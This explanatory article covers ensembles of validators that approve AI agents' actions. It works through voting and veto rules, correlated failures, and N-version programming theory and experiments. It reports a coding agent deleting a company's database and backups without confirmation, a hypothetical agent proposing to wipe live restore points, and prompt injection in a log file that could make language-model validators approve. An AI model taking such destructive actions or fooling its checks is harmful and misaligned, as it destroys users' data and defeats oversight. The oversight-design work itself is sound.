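# Diversity in AI validator ensembles when vendors, architectures and training sources are limited

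## What a validator ensemble is and why independence matters

A validator ensemble is a group of automated checkers, called validators, that judge an AI system's outputs or proposed actions before they take effect. Each validator accepts or rejects the output or action, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts into one decision. Engineers build ensembles because any single validator sometimes accepts things it should reject. A second validator is worth running only if it catches some of the errors the first one misses.

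Many of the items that validators judge are now actions by AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps on real computer systems. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), which proposes panels of validators to approve such steps, describes an agent that administers a database and has to keep disk use below 80%. After an alert, the agent finds that the volume for old backups is 95% full and concludes that old backup files can be deleted. It finds a directory named /backups/active/ and takes "active" to mean backups that are still compiling. The directory actually holds the live restore points, without which a disk failure would mean permanent loss of data. The agent proposes a command that deletes everything in the directory. The command's syntax is correct, and the agent has permission to run it.

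He and Yu's case is hypothetical, but something similar happened in April 2026. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, erased the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and then the backups. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, there was no confirmation request beforehand. PocketOS recovered the data two days later. Suppose several validators had to approve such a command before it ran.

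### The types of validator

A rule-based validator applies explicit rules, tests or proofs and contains no learned model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a paper on layered checks for agent actions, describes one in use, the default policy engine of AgentTrust. The engine compares the wording of a proposed action with 174 rules, each a text pattern, and returns allow, warn, block or review. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists several rule systems that check more than wording, including AgentSpec, where an operator writes rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, and Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call.

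A rule could stop the backup deletion. An operator could forbid any command that empties a directory under /backups/, and the rule would fire every time, however plausible the agent's explanation, though it would also block legitimate clear-outs. He and Yu therefore go slightly too far in saying that rules would fail because the command fits the permitted patterns and a static rule engine cannot weigh the context that makes it a disaster. The main problem is that somebody has to think of the rule beforehand. A validator's coverage is the share of fault types it can detect at all, and a rule set covers only the faults its writers foresaw.

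A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, fitted to labelled examples for one checking task. In malware detection, for example, engineers show the model many files marked malicious or harmless, and it learns to sort new ones. For the database agent, they might fit a classifier to several thousand past commands that administrators had marked safe or destructive, so nobody would have to define what makes a command destructive. But Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI models that write, defend and attack software, that a learned detector's picture of normal activity is only as complete as its training data. Clearing out old backups is routine in database work, so most examples of it in the log would be labelled "safe", and the classifier could easily approve a command to delete backups.

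A language-model validator is a general language model instructed to judge an output or action. *VEPA* (2026), a paper on guardrails for agents, gives the full instructions for one. The model must answer "allow" only when the event is safe, and "refuse" when the behaviour is unsafe or too ambiguous to allow. It must judge only the current action, using the earlier history as context, and give a reason for its decision. Of the validators described here, this one is the most likely to notice that "active" has two readings, but it may also accept the agent's explanation and repeat the mistake.

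A validator can combine these types. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* also lists GuardAgent, in which a separate guard agent writes checking code from a policy and runs it. One judge in *VEPA* is a language model that must go through a set of formal rules before it answers.

### Combining the verdicts

Validators make two kinds of error. A miss is when a validator accepts something it should have rejected, which here would mean losing the live restore points. A false alarm is when it rejects something it should have accepted, such as a request to prune backups that really are obsolete. The miss rate is measured only on flawed items and the false-alarm rate only on sound ones, so neither can be calculated from the other.

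The rule for combining verdicts trades wrong approvals against wrong rejections. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) presents a formal language for software teams that include AI agents. It treats the usual rules as different thresholds for the number of approvals an item needs. The loosest requires one approval. A majority rule requires more than half, and works best with an odd number of validators because an even number can tie. Unanimous approval requires all of them, so any validator can veto an item.

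Suppose three validators each miss 10% of flawed items and raise false alarms on 5% of sound ones. Suppose also that they err independently, meaning that one validator's error on an item doesn't change the chance that another errs on it. Under majority rule, a flawed item gets through if exactly two validators miss it or all three do. The probability that exactly two miss it is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, since there are three possible pairs, and the probability that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The total is 2.8%. The same calculation with 5% in place of 10% gives a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. The majority therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds than any single validator.

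If any one validator can reject an item, a flawed item gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1% of the time. But a sound item now needs all three to approve it, and the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

Some designs combine voting with vetoes. He and Yu use a weighted vote but let validators in certain critical roles block an action if their confidence in the rejection is high enough. Prifti and colleagues have validators return "pass", "warn" or "blocker". A single blocker stops the work regardless of the other votes. A warning counts as a missing approval, and if approvals then fall short, the agent can attempt a repair. The table includes a simple version, a majority vote in which one named validator also has a veto.

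| Rule for three independent validators | Flawed items missed | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One validator alone, for comparison | 10% | 5% |
| One approval is enough | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Majority, and one named validator may veto | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Any validator may veto | 0.1% | 14.3% |

The single veto seems a poor trade-off here because it removes less than one point of misses and adds four and a half points of false alarms. This is because the example assumes all three validators are equally good. A veto for one member makes sense when that member is much better than the others at catching some kind of fault, as a validator with access to the backup configuration might be in the database case.

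False alarms matter more when flawed proposals are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals and 100 of them are flawed. The majority rule lets through about three flawed proposals and stops about 70 sound ones. If every validator has a veto, the expected number of flawed proposals let through drops to 0.1, but about 1,400 sound ones are stopped. That trade-off may well be worthwhile for deletions that nobody can undo, but it almost certainly isn't for routine changes. Blocked proposals also usually go to a person, and He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve carelessly. The reviewer would then approve some of the flawed proposals that only the veto had caught. A universal veto also lets one broken validator, stuck on "reject", halt all work.

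### What independence buys

Every figure in the table outside the first row depends on the validators erring independently. If the three validators always erred on the same items, every rule would miss 10% and falsely reject 5%, the same as a single validator.

Independence matters more as layers are added. Defence in depth means stacking protections so that safety survives the failure of some of them, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If layers fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Five safeguards that each fail 1% of the time all fail together with probability 0.01⁵, or once in ten billion cases. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) get the same result with ten safeguards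 that each fail 10% of the time. Independent layers can therefore be fairly unreliable individually and still rarely all fail together. But if each of the ten fails exactly when the others do, a case Dung and Mai also consider, the stack fails 10% of the time and nine of its layers add no protection.

In the corresponding worst case for the five safeguards, all their failures come from one shared cause, so they fail together once in a hundred cases. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail because of the same event or defect. If a rarer shared cause disables all five safeguards once in a thousand cases, and their remaining failures are independent, they still fail together in about one case in a thousand. That is ten million times the rate expected if all their failures were independent. Adding a sixth safeguard exposed to the same cause would barely reduce the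 chance of joint failure. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered guardrails, includes a formal proposition that additional layers cannot certify a chance of joint failure below that of the common cause.

The PocketOS deletion involved a common-cause failure. By Crane's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data, and the hosting company's interface let one call wipe a volume and its backups together. The backups therefore gave PocketOS no protection against that call.

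Causes common to several validators are harder to see than a shared disk. In the backup case, the misleading directory name could fool every validator that reads it without checking the directory's contents. The agent might give all of them the same summary containing the mistake. Someone might have planted an instruction to approve in a log file, an attack known as prompt injection, which could work on every language-model validator in the panel but not on a rule-based one. Or the validators may have learned from much the same text that clearing out old backups is good practice. In each case the likely result is a joint miss, in which two or more validators miss the same flawed item.

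Validators can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some items are hard for all of them. Drawing on older work on software reliability, Ghanem stresses that even separately developed checkers tend to fail on those items.

### Different names, different vendors, different failures

Validators with different roles can still make the same errors. He and Yu give the example roles of a security auditor, a database administrator, a compliance officer and a cost optimiser. Each role consists largely of instructions to a model, and all four could run on the same model. The different instructions may direct attention to different things, which has some value, but all four validators would still share the model's weaknesses. He and Yu therefore require different model families (a family is a line of models from one developer) as well as different roles.

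Buying from different vendors is a better precaution, though still an indirect one. Engineers have long used organisational separation as a stand-in for independence. Under the verification standard IEEE 1012, for example, an independent verifier should be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet these conditions and still license the same AI model, or adapt their models from the same base. In Ghanem's analysis, independence is a property of a pair, so the same validator may be independent of one agent and share the blind spots of another. A pair can also lose its independence during a review if one reviewer sees the other's verdict before forming a view, regardless of who employs them.

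An ensemble protects the database better than a single validator only if its validators fail on different items. Suppose two validators check the same 100 flawed proposals, each misses ten, and a proposal is blocked if either rejects it. If both miss the same ten, ten get through. If their misses are independent, about one gets through, and if they have no misses in common, none does. Each validator has a miss rate of 10% in all three cases, so an operator cannot tell which case applies from separate test scores and needs the item-by-item record of both validators.

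In practice, such validators are hard to find. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and an operator who wants the strongest judges has to choose among them. Those companies train on overlapping public text, and models with different brand names may share a base model or have been trained on the outputs of the same teacher model. He and Yu therefore expect failures to remain somewhat correlated even across model families, and *SAGE* calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". Rule-based validators do not share these origins, and Ghanem counts them as a real source of independence for the faults they cover. They can't catch a fault that nobody has written a rule for, and the misread directory name may be one.

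## How joint failure is calculated and measured

In the 1980s, engineers studying an older kind of ensemble, N-version programming, worked out how much joint failure increases when some items are hard for every checker. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and a vote decides the output. Its supporters hoped that teams who never spoke to one another would write programs that failed independently.

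### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was unrealistic. They imagined a large population of programmers who might write the program, and defined θ(x) as the share whose version would fail on input x. Later writers call θ the difficulty function. For validators, θ(x) is the probability that a validator picked at random from all those somebody might have built in a particular way misses the flawed item x.

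Pick two validators from this population, separately and at random, and give both the same item. The choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other, so for that item the probability that both miss it is θ(x) × θ(x). The joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all the flawed items that will arrive, with common items counting for more. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

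joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The average of θ is a single validator's miss rate. Its square is the rate at which two validators would both miss an item if their failures were independent, and the variance of θ is the amount by which that estimate is too low. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every item is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

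Suppose each validator misses 40% of the hardest fifth of flawed items and 2.5% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025, or 10%. If misses were independent across all flawed items, two such validators would both miss 1% of them. With independence only within each difficulty group, they both miss 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025², or 3.25%.

This figure can also be calculated by updating the probability that an item is hard after the first validator misses it. Eight of every ten misses fall in the hardest fifth of items, so a miss raises that probability from 20% to 80%. The second validator then misses the item with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.025, or 32.5%, compared with its overall miss rate of 10%. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applies the same reasoning to a cooling system with two pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions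 are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Three validators of this kind do much worse than the three independent ones in the earlier table, although each still misses 10% of flawed items. A majority vote lets through 7.2% of flawed items instead of 2.8%. If any single validator can veto an item, 1.3% get through instead of 0.1%.

Assuming independence underestimates joint failure most when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a hypothetical example with five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. Eckhardt and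 Lee's illustration used programs that fail twice in 10,000 runs on average. A majority vote among five of them cut failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions, where independent programs would have needed five. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the difficulty distribution behind these numbers because nobody had measured one.

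The rate of joint failure alone doesn't show whether two validators are independent. Even two independent validators will both miss 9% of flawed items, on average, if each has a 30% chance of missing any given one.

The theory gives averages over all possible pairs. A particular pair may do better or worse, and Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs from the same population could fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues add that nobody can estimate θ(x) for real software, since that would take many separately written versions of the same program. Language-model validators are easier to study because an operator can run dozens of models and prompts on one item for little money. Unlike an ordinary program, a model may also accept an item on one run and reject it on the next. Littlewood's 1996 paper covers this case because it deals with components such as pumps, which may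 fail today in conditions where they worked yesterday.

Repeated runs of one model fit the theory well. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which small models repeatedly estimated unknown quantities. After subtracting the average error for each item, the researchers found almost no correlation between the remaining errors of two runs (between −0.010 and 0.032). The runs were therefore nearly independent on any given item, but they shared that item's average error, which averaging more runs could not remove.

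### Making the hard inputs differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Engineers call this forced diversity. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the joint miss rate for a validator of type A and one of type B is

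joint miss rate = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the items that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If each item is equally hard for A and B, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so a pair can fail together less often than it would if the two failed independently.

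If the miss rates stay the same as before but A's hardest fifth and B's hardest fifth have no items in common, the probability that both miss is 0.4 × 0.025, or 1%, on either validator's hard items. On the remaining three-fifths, it is 0.025², or about 0.06%. Overall, the two validators jointly miss 0.44% of flawed items, less than half the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

Validators A and B can share some hard items and still miss the same item less often than two validators of the same type. If half of A's hard items are also hard for B, the joint miss rate is 1.84%, compared with 3.25% for a same-type pair. If a fifth are, the covariance is zero and the joint miss rate is exactly 1%.

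Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They mention only one experimental case in which it was negative, and they call it "rather a contrived one". Ghanem explains that the covariance is usually positive because it cannot be negative when some underlying difficulty makes an item harder for both validators. Shared training data increases the overlap between their failures.

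A more diverse partner can also be a worse choice if it is less accurate. Suppose a validator misses 40% of flawed items, regardless of how hard they are. Its errors are independent of A's, but it and A would both miss 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, of flawed items. Two validators of type A would both miss only 3.25%.

Joint failure also depends on how the validators' verdicts are combined. Where any validator may veto, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, the best design uses all the available methods and spreads them as evenly as possible. With five validators and three methods, two of A, two of B and one of C is better than three of A and one each of B and C. No such rule holds for majority votes. If three validators always miss the same 10% of flawed items, a majority vote also misses 10%. Three validators with different blind spots can do worse. Suppose 15% of the flawed items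 are divided into three equal blocks, and the first validator misses blocks one and two, the second misses two and three, and the third misses one and three. Each validator still misses 10%, but each block is missed by two of the three validators, so the majority vote misses 15%. If each validator had a veto, the same ensemble would miss none of the flawed items.

### Majority votes and Condorcet's theorem

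The usual argument for large panels is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choosing between two options err independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that a majority of twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, is right more than 99.999% of the time.

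The effect of correlation on majority voting depends on how difficulty is spread across items. Suppose validators err independently on any given item, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A majority vote among very many validators then catches every flawed item that fewer than half of them would miss and lets through every flawed item that more than half would miss. In the running example, even the hardest items get past only 40% of validators, so a vote with enough validators would catch every flawed item, and correlation only slows the improvement from adding validators.

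Slightly different numbers give a very different result. Suppose each validator misses 60% of the hardest 15% of items and 1.2% of the rest, which is again about 10% overall. A majority of three misses 9.8%, a majority of nine misses 11%, and the miss rate approaches 15% as the panel grows. Adding voters beyond three makes this panel worse because the typical voter is wrong on the hardest items. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in some of their examples, where failures fell and then rose as versions were added. Condorcet's condition therefore has to hold for each item, and an average accuracy of 90% doesn't guarantee that.

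Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model in which some items are always this hard. Each validator gives an item a hidden score, which is partly its own and partly common to the whole panel, and votes according to whether the score passes a cutoff. If every validator is right with probability p and their scores have correlation ρ, the error of an infinitely large majority is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 90% and ρ at 0.6, that is about 4.9%. No number of additional validators would bring it lower. (The correlation between hidden scores is higher than the correlation between the resulting errors, so the two are not interchangeable.)

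A veto is more robust than a majority, but it still gains far less from extra checks than it would if their misses were independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a series of checks in which each item has its own probability of slipping past a check. If that probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, the chance of a flawed item passing all k checks falls as a power of k rather than exponentially. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.25 between misses, ten checks still let through about one flawed item in a thousand, compared with one in ten billion if misses were independent. Repeating the checks has no effect on flaws they cannot detect at all.

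Correlation also changes what a unanimous vote means. If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time and all agree, Sasahara and colleagues' formula gives a 98.6% chance that they are right. If the five always err together, the chance is only 70%, but the user sees the same unanimous vote. Independent advisers should sometimes disagree. If the twenty advisers with 90% accuracy were independent, at least two would be on each side in about 61% of votes. A panel that disagrees much less than this may be correlated, although easy questions or unequal accuracy can have the same effect.

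Li and Hai point out that validators' votes may be more strongly correlated on flawed items than on sound ones, which can make a unanimous approval weaker evidence of soundness than a split vote. Suppose five validators each approve 80% of sound items, independently, and 20% of flawed items, always in unison. A sound item gets all five votes 33% of the time and a flawed one 20% of the time, so unanimous approval is fairly weak evidence that an item is sound. But a flawed item never gets exactly four votes, so an item approved four to one is certainly sound. This extreme case shows why an operator should measure dependence separately on flawed and sound items.

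### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

The standard measure of dependence between two validators is the correlation between their errors. Write down 1 for each item that a validator gets wrong and 0 for each one it gets right, do the same for the other validator, and calculate the ordinary correlation between the two lists. For lists of zeros and ones, statisticians call it phi. If two validators miss fractions a and b of the flawed items and jointly miss a fraction j,

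phi = (j − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

In the running example, two validators check 400 flawed items. Each misses 40, including 13 that both miss. The individual miss rates, a and b, are therefore 0.1, the joint miss rate, j, is 0.0325, and phi is 0.0225/0.09, or 0.25. He and Yu define the correlation in the same way, separately for each domain. Without better evidence, they treat validators from the same model family as highly correlated, with a phi of up to 1.

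Pooling flawed and sound items can make validators' errors correlate even when they are independent within each group. For example, if two such validators each miss 30% of flawed items and falsely reject 1% of sound ones, their phi on a test set that is half flawed and half sound is 0.16, because both err more often on flawed items.

For a whole panel, the effective number of votes turns the correlations into a single figure. It comes from the variance of the share of validators that are right. For k independent validators with accuracy p, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/k, so it shrinks as the panel grows. If the average correlation between pairs is r, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance as p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)r). That is the variance an independent panel would have if it had only

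effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies this formula to panels of language models. It comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for interviewing people who resemble one another, such as members of one household.

Five language models from five vendors, with a correlation r of 0.3 between every pair, are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or 2.27, independent votes. A sixth model with the same correlations raises the figure to 2.40, and a hundred models would give 3.26. Adding more models can't raise it above 1/r, which is 3.33 here.

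If the sixth member is instead a rule-based validator whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 with each model's, ten of the fifteen pairs have a correlation of 0.3 and five have 0.05, so the average is 0.217. The effective number of votes is then 6/(1 + 5 × 0.217), or 2.88. The rule-based validator adds 0.61 effective votes, compared with 0.13 for a sixth language model.

The formula assumes that validators have similar accuracy and that all pairs have similar correlations, which isn't true of a mixed panel. Kohli therefore also uses a version without this assumption, which divides k by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. This eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in errors follows a single common pattern. The result is the same 2.27 for five models but 2.71 for the mixed panel, so the benefit of the rule-based validator is somewhat smaller by this measure.

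A more serious weakness is that the formula doesn't include accuracy. If a coin toss replaced the rule-based validator, its errors would have no correlation with the other validators' errors, so the effective number of votes would rise to 3.00, higher than with a useful validator. The formula doesn't include coverage either, and a rule-based validator may have a low correlation with the models because it catches flaws they miss or because it misses nearly everything outside one narrow class of faults. The effective number of votes is therefore useful only alongside each validator's miss rate for every class of fault.

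Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often three or more validators fail together, as *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on language models that give trading signals, notes. Suppose three validators each miss 10% of flawed items and every pair jointly misses 1%, as independence predicts. All three might miss the same 1%, or they might have no miss in common. If any one validator can veto an item, the ensemble's miss rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 1%, while independence predicts 0.1%. The number of items that the whole ensemble misses has to be counted directly.

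### The coincident-failure ratio

Phi has another drawback for safety work, which is that it can make a large increase in joint misses look small. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio compares the observed rate of joint failure with the rate that independence predicts. Ghanem defines it for a builder, the model that writes code or proposes actions, and the validator that checks it:

coincident-failure ratio = share of outputs that are flawed and pass the check / (builder's flaw rate × validator's miss rate)

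Joint failure can be measured by dividing the validator's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on planted flaws, which have to come from someone other than the builder. Suppose 500 of a builder's outputs contain flaws and the validator misses 10% of independently planted flaws. If the builder and validator failed independently, about 50 of the builder's flaws would get through. If 120 get through, the validator has missed 24% of them, and the ratio is 2.4. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio below 1 is the better-than-independent case that Littlewood and Miller described.

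Ratios above 1 are likely when a model checks its own work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites a 2025 study by Tsui of 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, although they caught the same errors when those came from outside the model.

For two validators, the equivalent ratio is their joint miss rate divided by the product of their separate miss rates on the same flawed items. The table compares it with phi.

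| Two validators | Joint miss rate | Phi | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misses 10%, same hardest fifth | 3.25% | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Each misses 10%, separate hardest fifths | 0.44% | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Each misses 1%, with the same phi as the first pair | 0.26% | 0.25 | 25.8 |
| One misses 10%, the other 1%, and the first misses everything the second misses | 1% | 0.30 | 10 |

The third pair has the same phi as the first, but joint misses are almost 26 times as common as independence predicts. Even when phi looks modest, good validators can be much less safe together than their separate scores suggest. In the last pair, the weaker validator never catches anything that the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection when either can veto. Phi is still only 0.30, the highest value possible for two validators with such different miss rates. The joint miss rate is the safest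 figure to report, with phi and the ratio to help explain it.

### Building a probe set

Everyday logs are a poor source for these figures because when all the validators accept a flawed item, nobody knows it was flawed until the damage appears, and perhaps not even then. An operator needs a probe set of items with known flaws, together with matched sound items.

Ghanem's protocol uses some flawed items produced by the builder and others planted independently, to test whether the validator is especially weak on the builder's own mistakes. The flaws should span every class of fault that matters, and results should be reported separately for each class, because a validator might be independent of the builder on memory errors but share its blind spots about permissions.

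The sound items should closely resemble the flawed ones. For the database agent, an operator could collect several hundred legitimate commands to clear old backups, then change the contents of some of the directories so that the same commands would delete live restore points. The operator could then identify a validator that rejects every deletion, because it would catch all the flawed commands but also raise false alarms on the sound ones.

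Li and Hai built two of their four test sets this way. They planted one arithmetic error in half of 400 solutions to school maths problems. For code review they used 357 short programs, 157 of which contained a small change. Because a random change to a program is sometimes harmless, they confirmed that each one made the program fail an official test. Planted errors may still be easier to spot than an agent's real mistakes, which often come with a plausible explanation. This is another reason to include some real mistakes from the builder's own agents.

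Wrong labels are especially harmful when measuring joint failure. Suppose 30 of 3,000 items labeled as flawed are actually sound. Good validators will correctly accept most of them, so the results will include up to 30 false joint misses. Two independent validators with 10% miss rates would produce about 30 real ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that 5.5% of the answers in its key looked doubtful. Removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%, so wrong labels were not the main cause of shared error in that study.

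Measuring a rare joint miss rate takes many flawed items. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n independent flawed items is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 3,000 items, this chance is 5% when q is about 0.001, so an operator who tests two validators on 3,000 flawed items and sees no joint miss can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Two independent validators that each miss 1% of flawed items would have a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and showing that the rate is that low would take about 30,000 flawed items with no joint miss. Splitting the 3,000 items evenly among ten classes of fault leaves 300 in each, enough to show a rate below about 1 in 100 for each class if there are no joint misses.

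The items also have to be different from one another. Three thousand rewordings of thirty flaws give little more information than the thirty flaws. A better way to reduce the number of items needed is to include a larger share of hard items than would occur naturally, then correct the estimate for that share. In the running example, the hardest fifth of items accounts for more than 98% of the joint misses, so easy items contribute little to the estimate. This works only if the operator can tell which items are hard without looking at the validators' own errors.

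Li and Hai could not estimate correlations for validators that accept or reject almost everything. If a validator has missed only two items, one more shared miss changes phi greatly. Phi is undefined for a validator that misses nothing in the probe set.

An operator who compares many pairs and picks the one with the lowest correlation will tend to pick a pair whose correlation is low partly by chance. Li and Hai estimated correlations on the odd-numbered items in each set and tested their predictions on the even-numbered ones. An operator could use a similar split to see how much of the apparent diversity was due to chance.

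### Whether shared difficulty counts as dependence

In the running example, the two validators have a phi of 0.25 across all items. But they err independently within the hardest fifth of items and within the rest, so the correlation disappears when each group is measured separately. Researchers disagree about whether such validators are dependent.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that whether models show "monoculture", meaning that they agree more than they should, depends on choices the analyst makes. Any such claim needs a baseline for how much agreement to expect. A common baseline uses only the models' accuracy and assumes their errors are independent. Two models that are each right on 80% of questions should then both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, for a total agreement of 68%. Any further agreement counts as excess. But if some questions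 are easy and others hard, two models will agree more than this even if they have nothing else in common.

To test how much question difficulty affects the measured correlation between models, Jo and colleagues reanalysed two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 72 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 451 models and 11,994 questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts the probability of a correct answer from both. They subtracted the predictions from the actual results and calculated how the differences correlated between models. These correlations were much smaller than those from earlier methods by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, which did not include question difficulty in the baseline. Some went from strongly positive to slightly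 negative.

Jo and colleagues don't conclude from this that the models were largely independent. They prove that a baseline that allows for enough hidden properties of the items can account for any pattern of dependence. If the items are sorted into types according to exactly which models get them right, each model's results are the same throughout a type, so no correlation can remain within it, even if all the models are copies of one another.

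The estimate of difficulty also depends on which models supply the data, so shared blind spots are hardest to detect when every model in the data has them. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the correlations between those models almost vanished, because a question that all of them got wrong looked like a hard question. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers, which got some of those questions right. Likewise, 40 random forests (prediction models that each combine many decision trees) looked uncorrelated until other types of model were added to the comparison.

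Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline for theoretical reasons, trying several reasonable ones and investigating any differences. When they did this for the collection of 451 models, they found two clusters that matched the models' developers and families better than the subjects the models were good at. They concluded that this collection contains some real monoculture, but they could not decide whether the 72 models do.

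Kohli's results point towards real dependence. Each test question had labels from 100 people, so Kohli could measure difficulty by how much they disagreed, without using the models' errors. This avoids the circularity that Jo and colleagues describe. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved, or 13.5% when the questions were divided into ten levels of difficulty instead of three. But questions that divide people aren't necessarily hard for models, so the method may miss some of the difficulty the models share. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, using an index that weights two models' shared failures by the difficulty of the item.

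An operator who wants to know how many flawed items will get through needs to include those missed because they were hard for both validators. The two validators in the running example jointly miss 3.25% of flawed items from all causes, and a missed flaw does the same harm however hard it was to spot. The adjusted correlation is useful for checking whether the validators have something in common beyond the difficulty of the items, such as training data or a shared ancestor.

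Even then, Littlewood and colleagues stress that difficulty depends on how people build the checker, so an operator should be careful about treating it as a fixed property of the item. For example, the misleading directory name in the backup case does not affect a script that lists the files inside. If the analyst estimates difficulty from language models alone, the baseline will include shared errors that a different type of validator could remove.

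## Experiments with independently written programs

Experiments on N-version programming are the cleanest tests of whether separately produced components fail independently, because researchers can run dozens of programs on a million inputs and record every output that differs from a known correct answer. Validators are harder to score, since people may disagree about whether an action was acceptable. In both cases, though, several makers follow the same instructions independently, and a vote combines the results.

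### Twenty-seven student programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment designed to test independence statistically. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program had to check fifteen geometric conditions on a set of radar points, such as whether they fit inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

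Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. They accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests, with different tests for each program so that one test set would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

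The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs failed together even when their programmers were 3,000 miles apart. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The same Irvine program and another from Virginia failed together 325 times, about 150 times as often as expected if their failures were independent, although their phi is only 0.22. Other pairs were close to independent. The worst Irvine program and one from Virginia failed together 15 times, compared with the 11 expected by chance.

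About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does once a computer rounds the numbers. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that several other joint failures came from apparently different logical errors that made programs fail on the same unusual inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model allows for this because it requires only that some inputs are harder than others.

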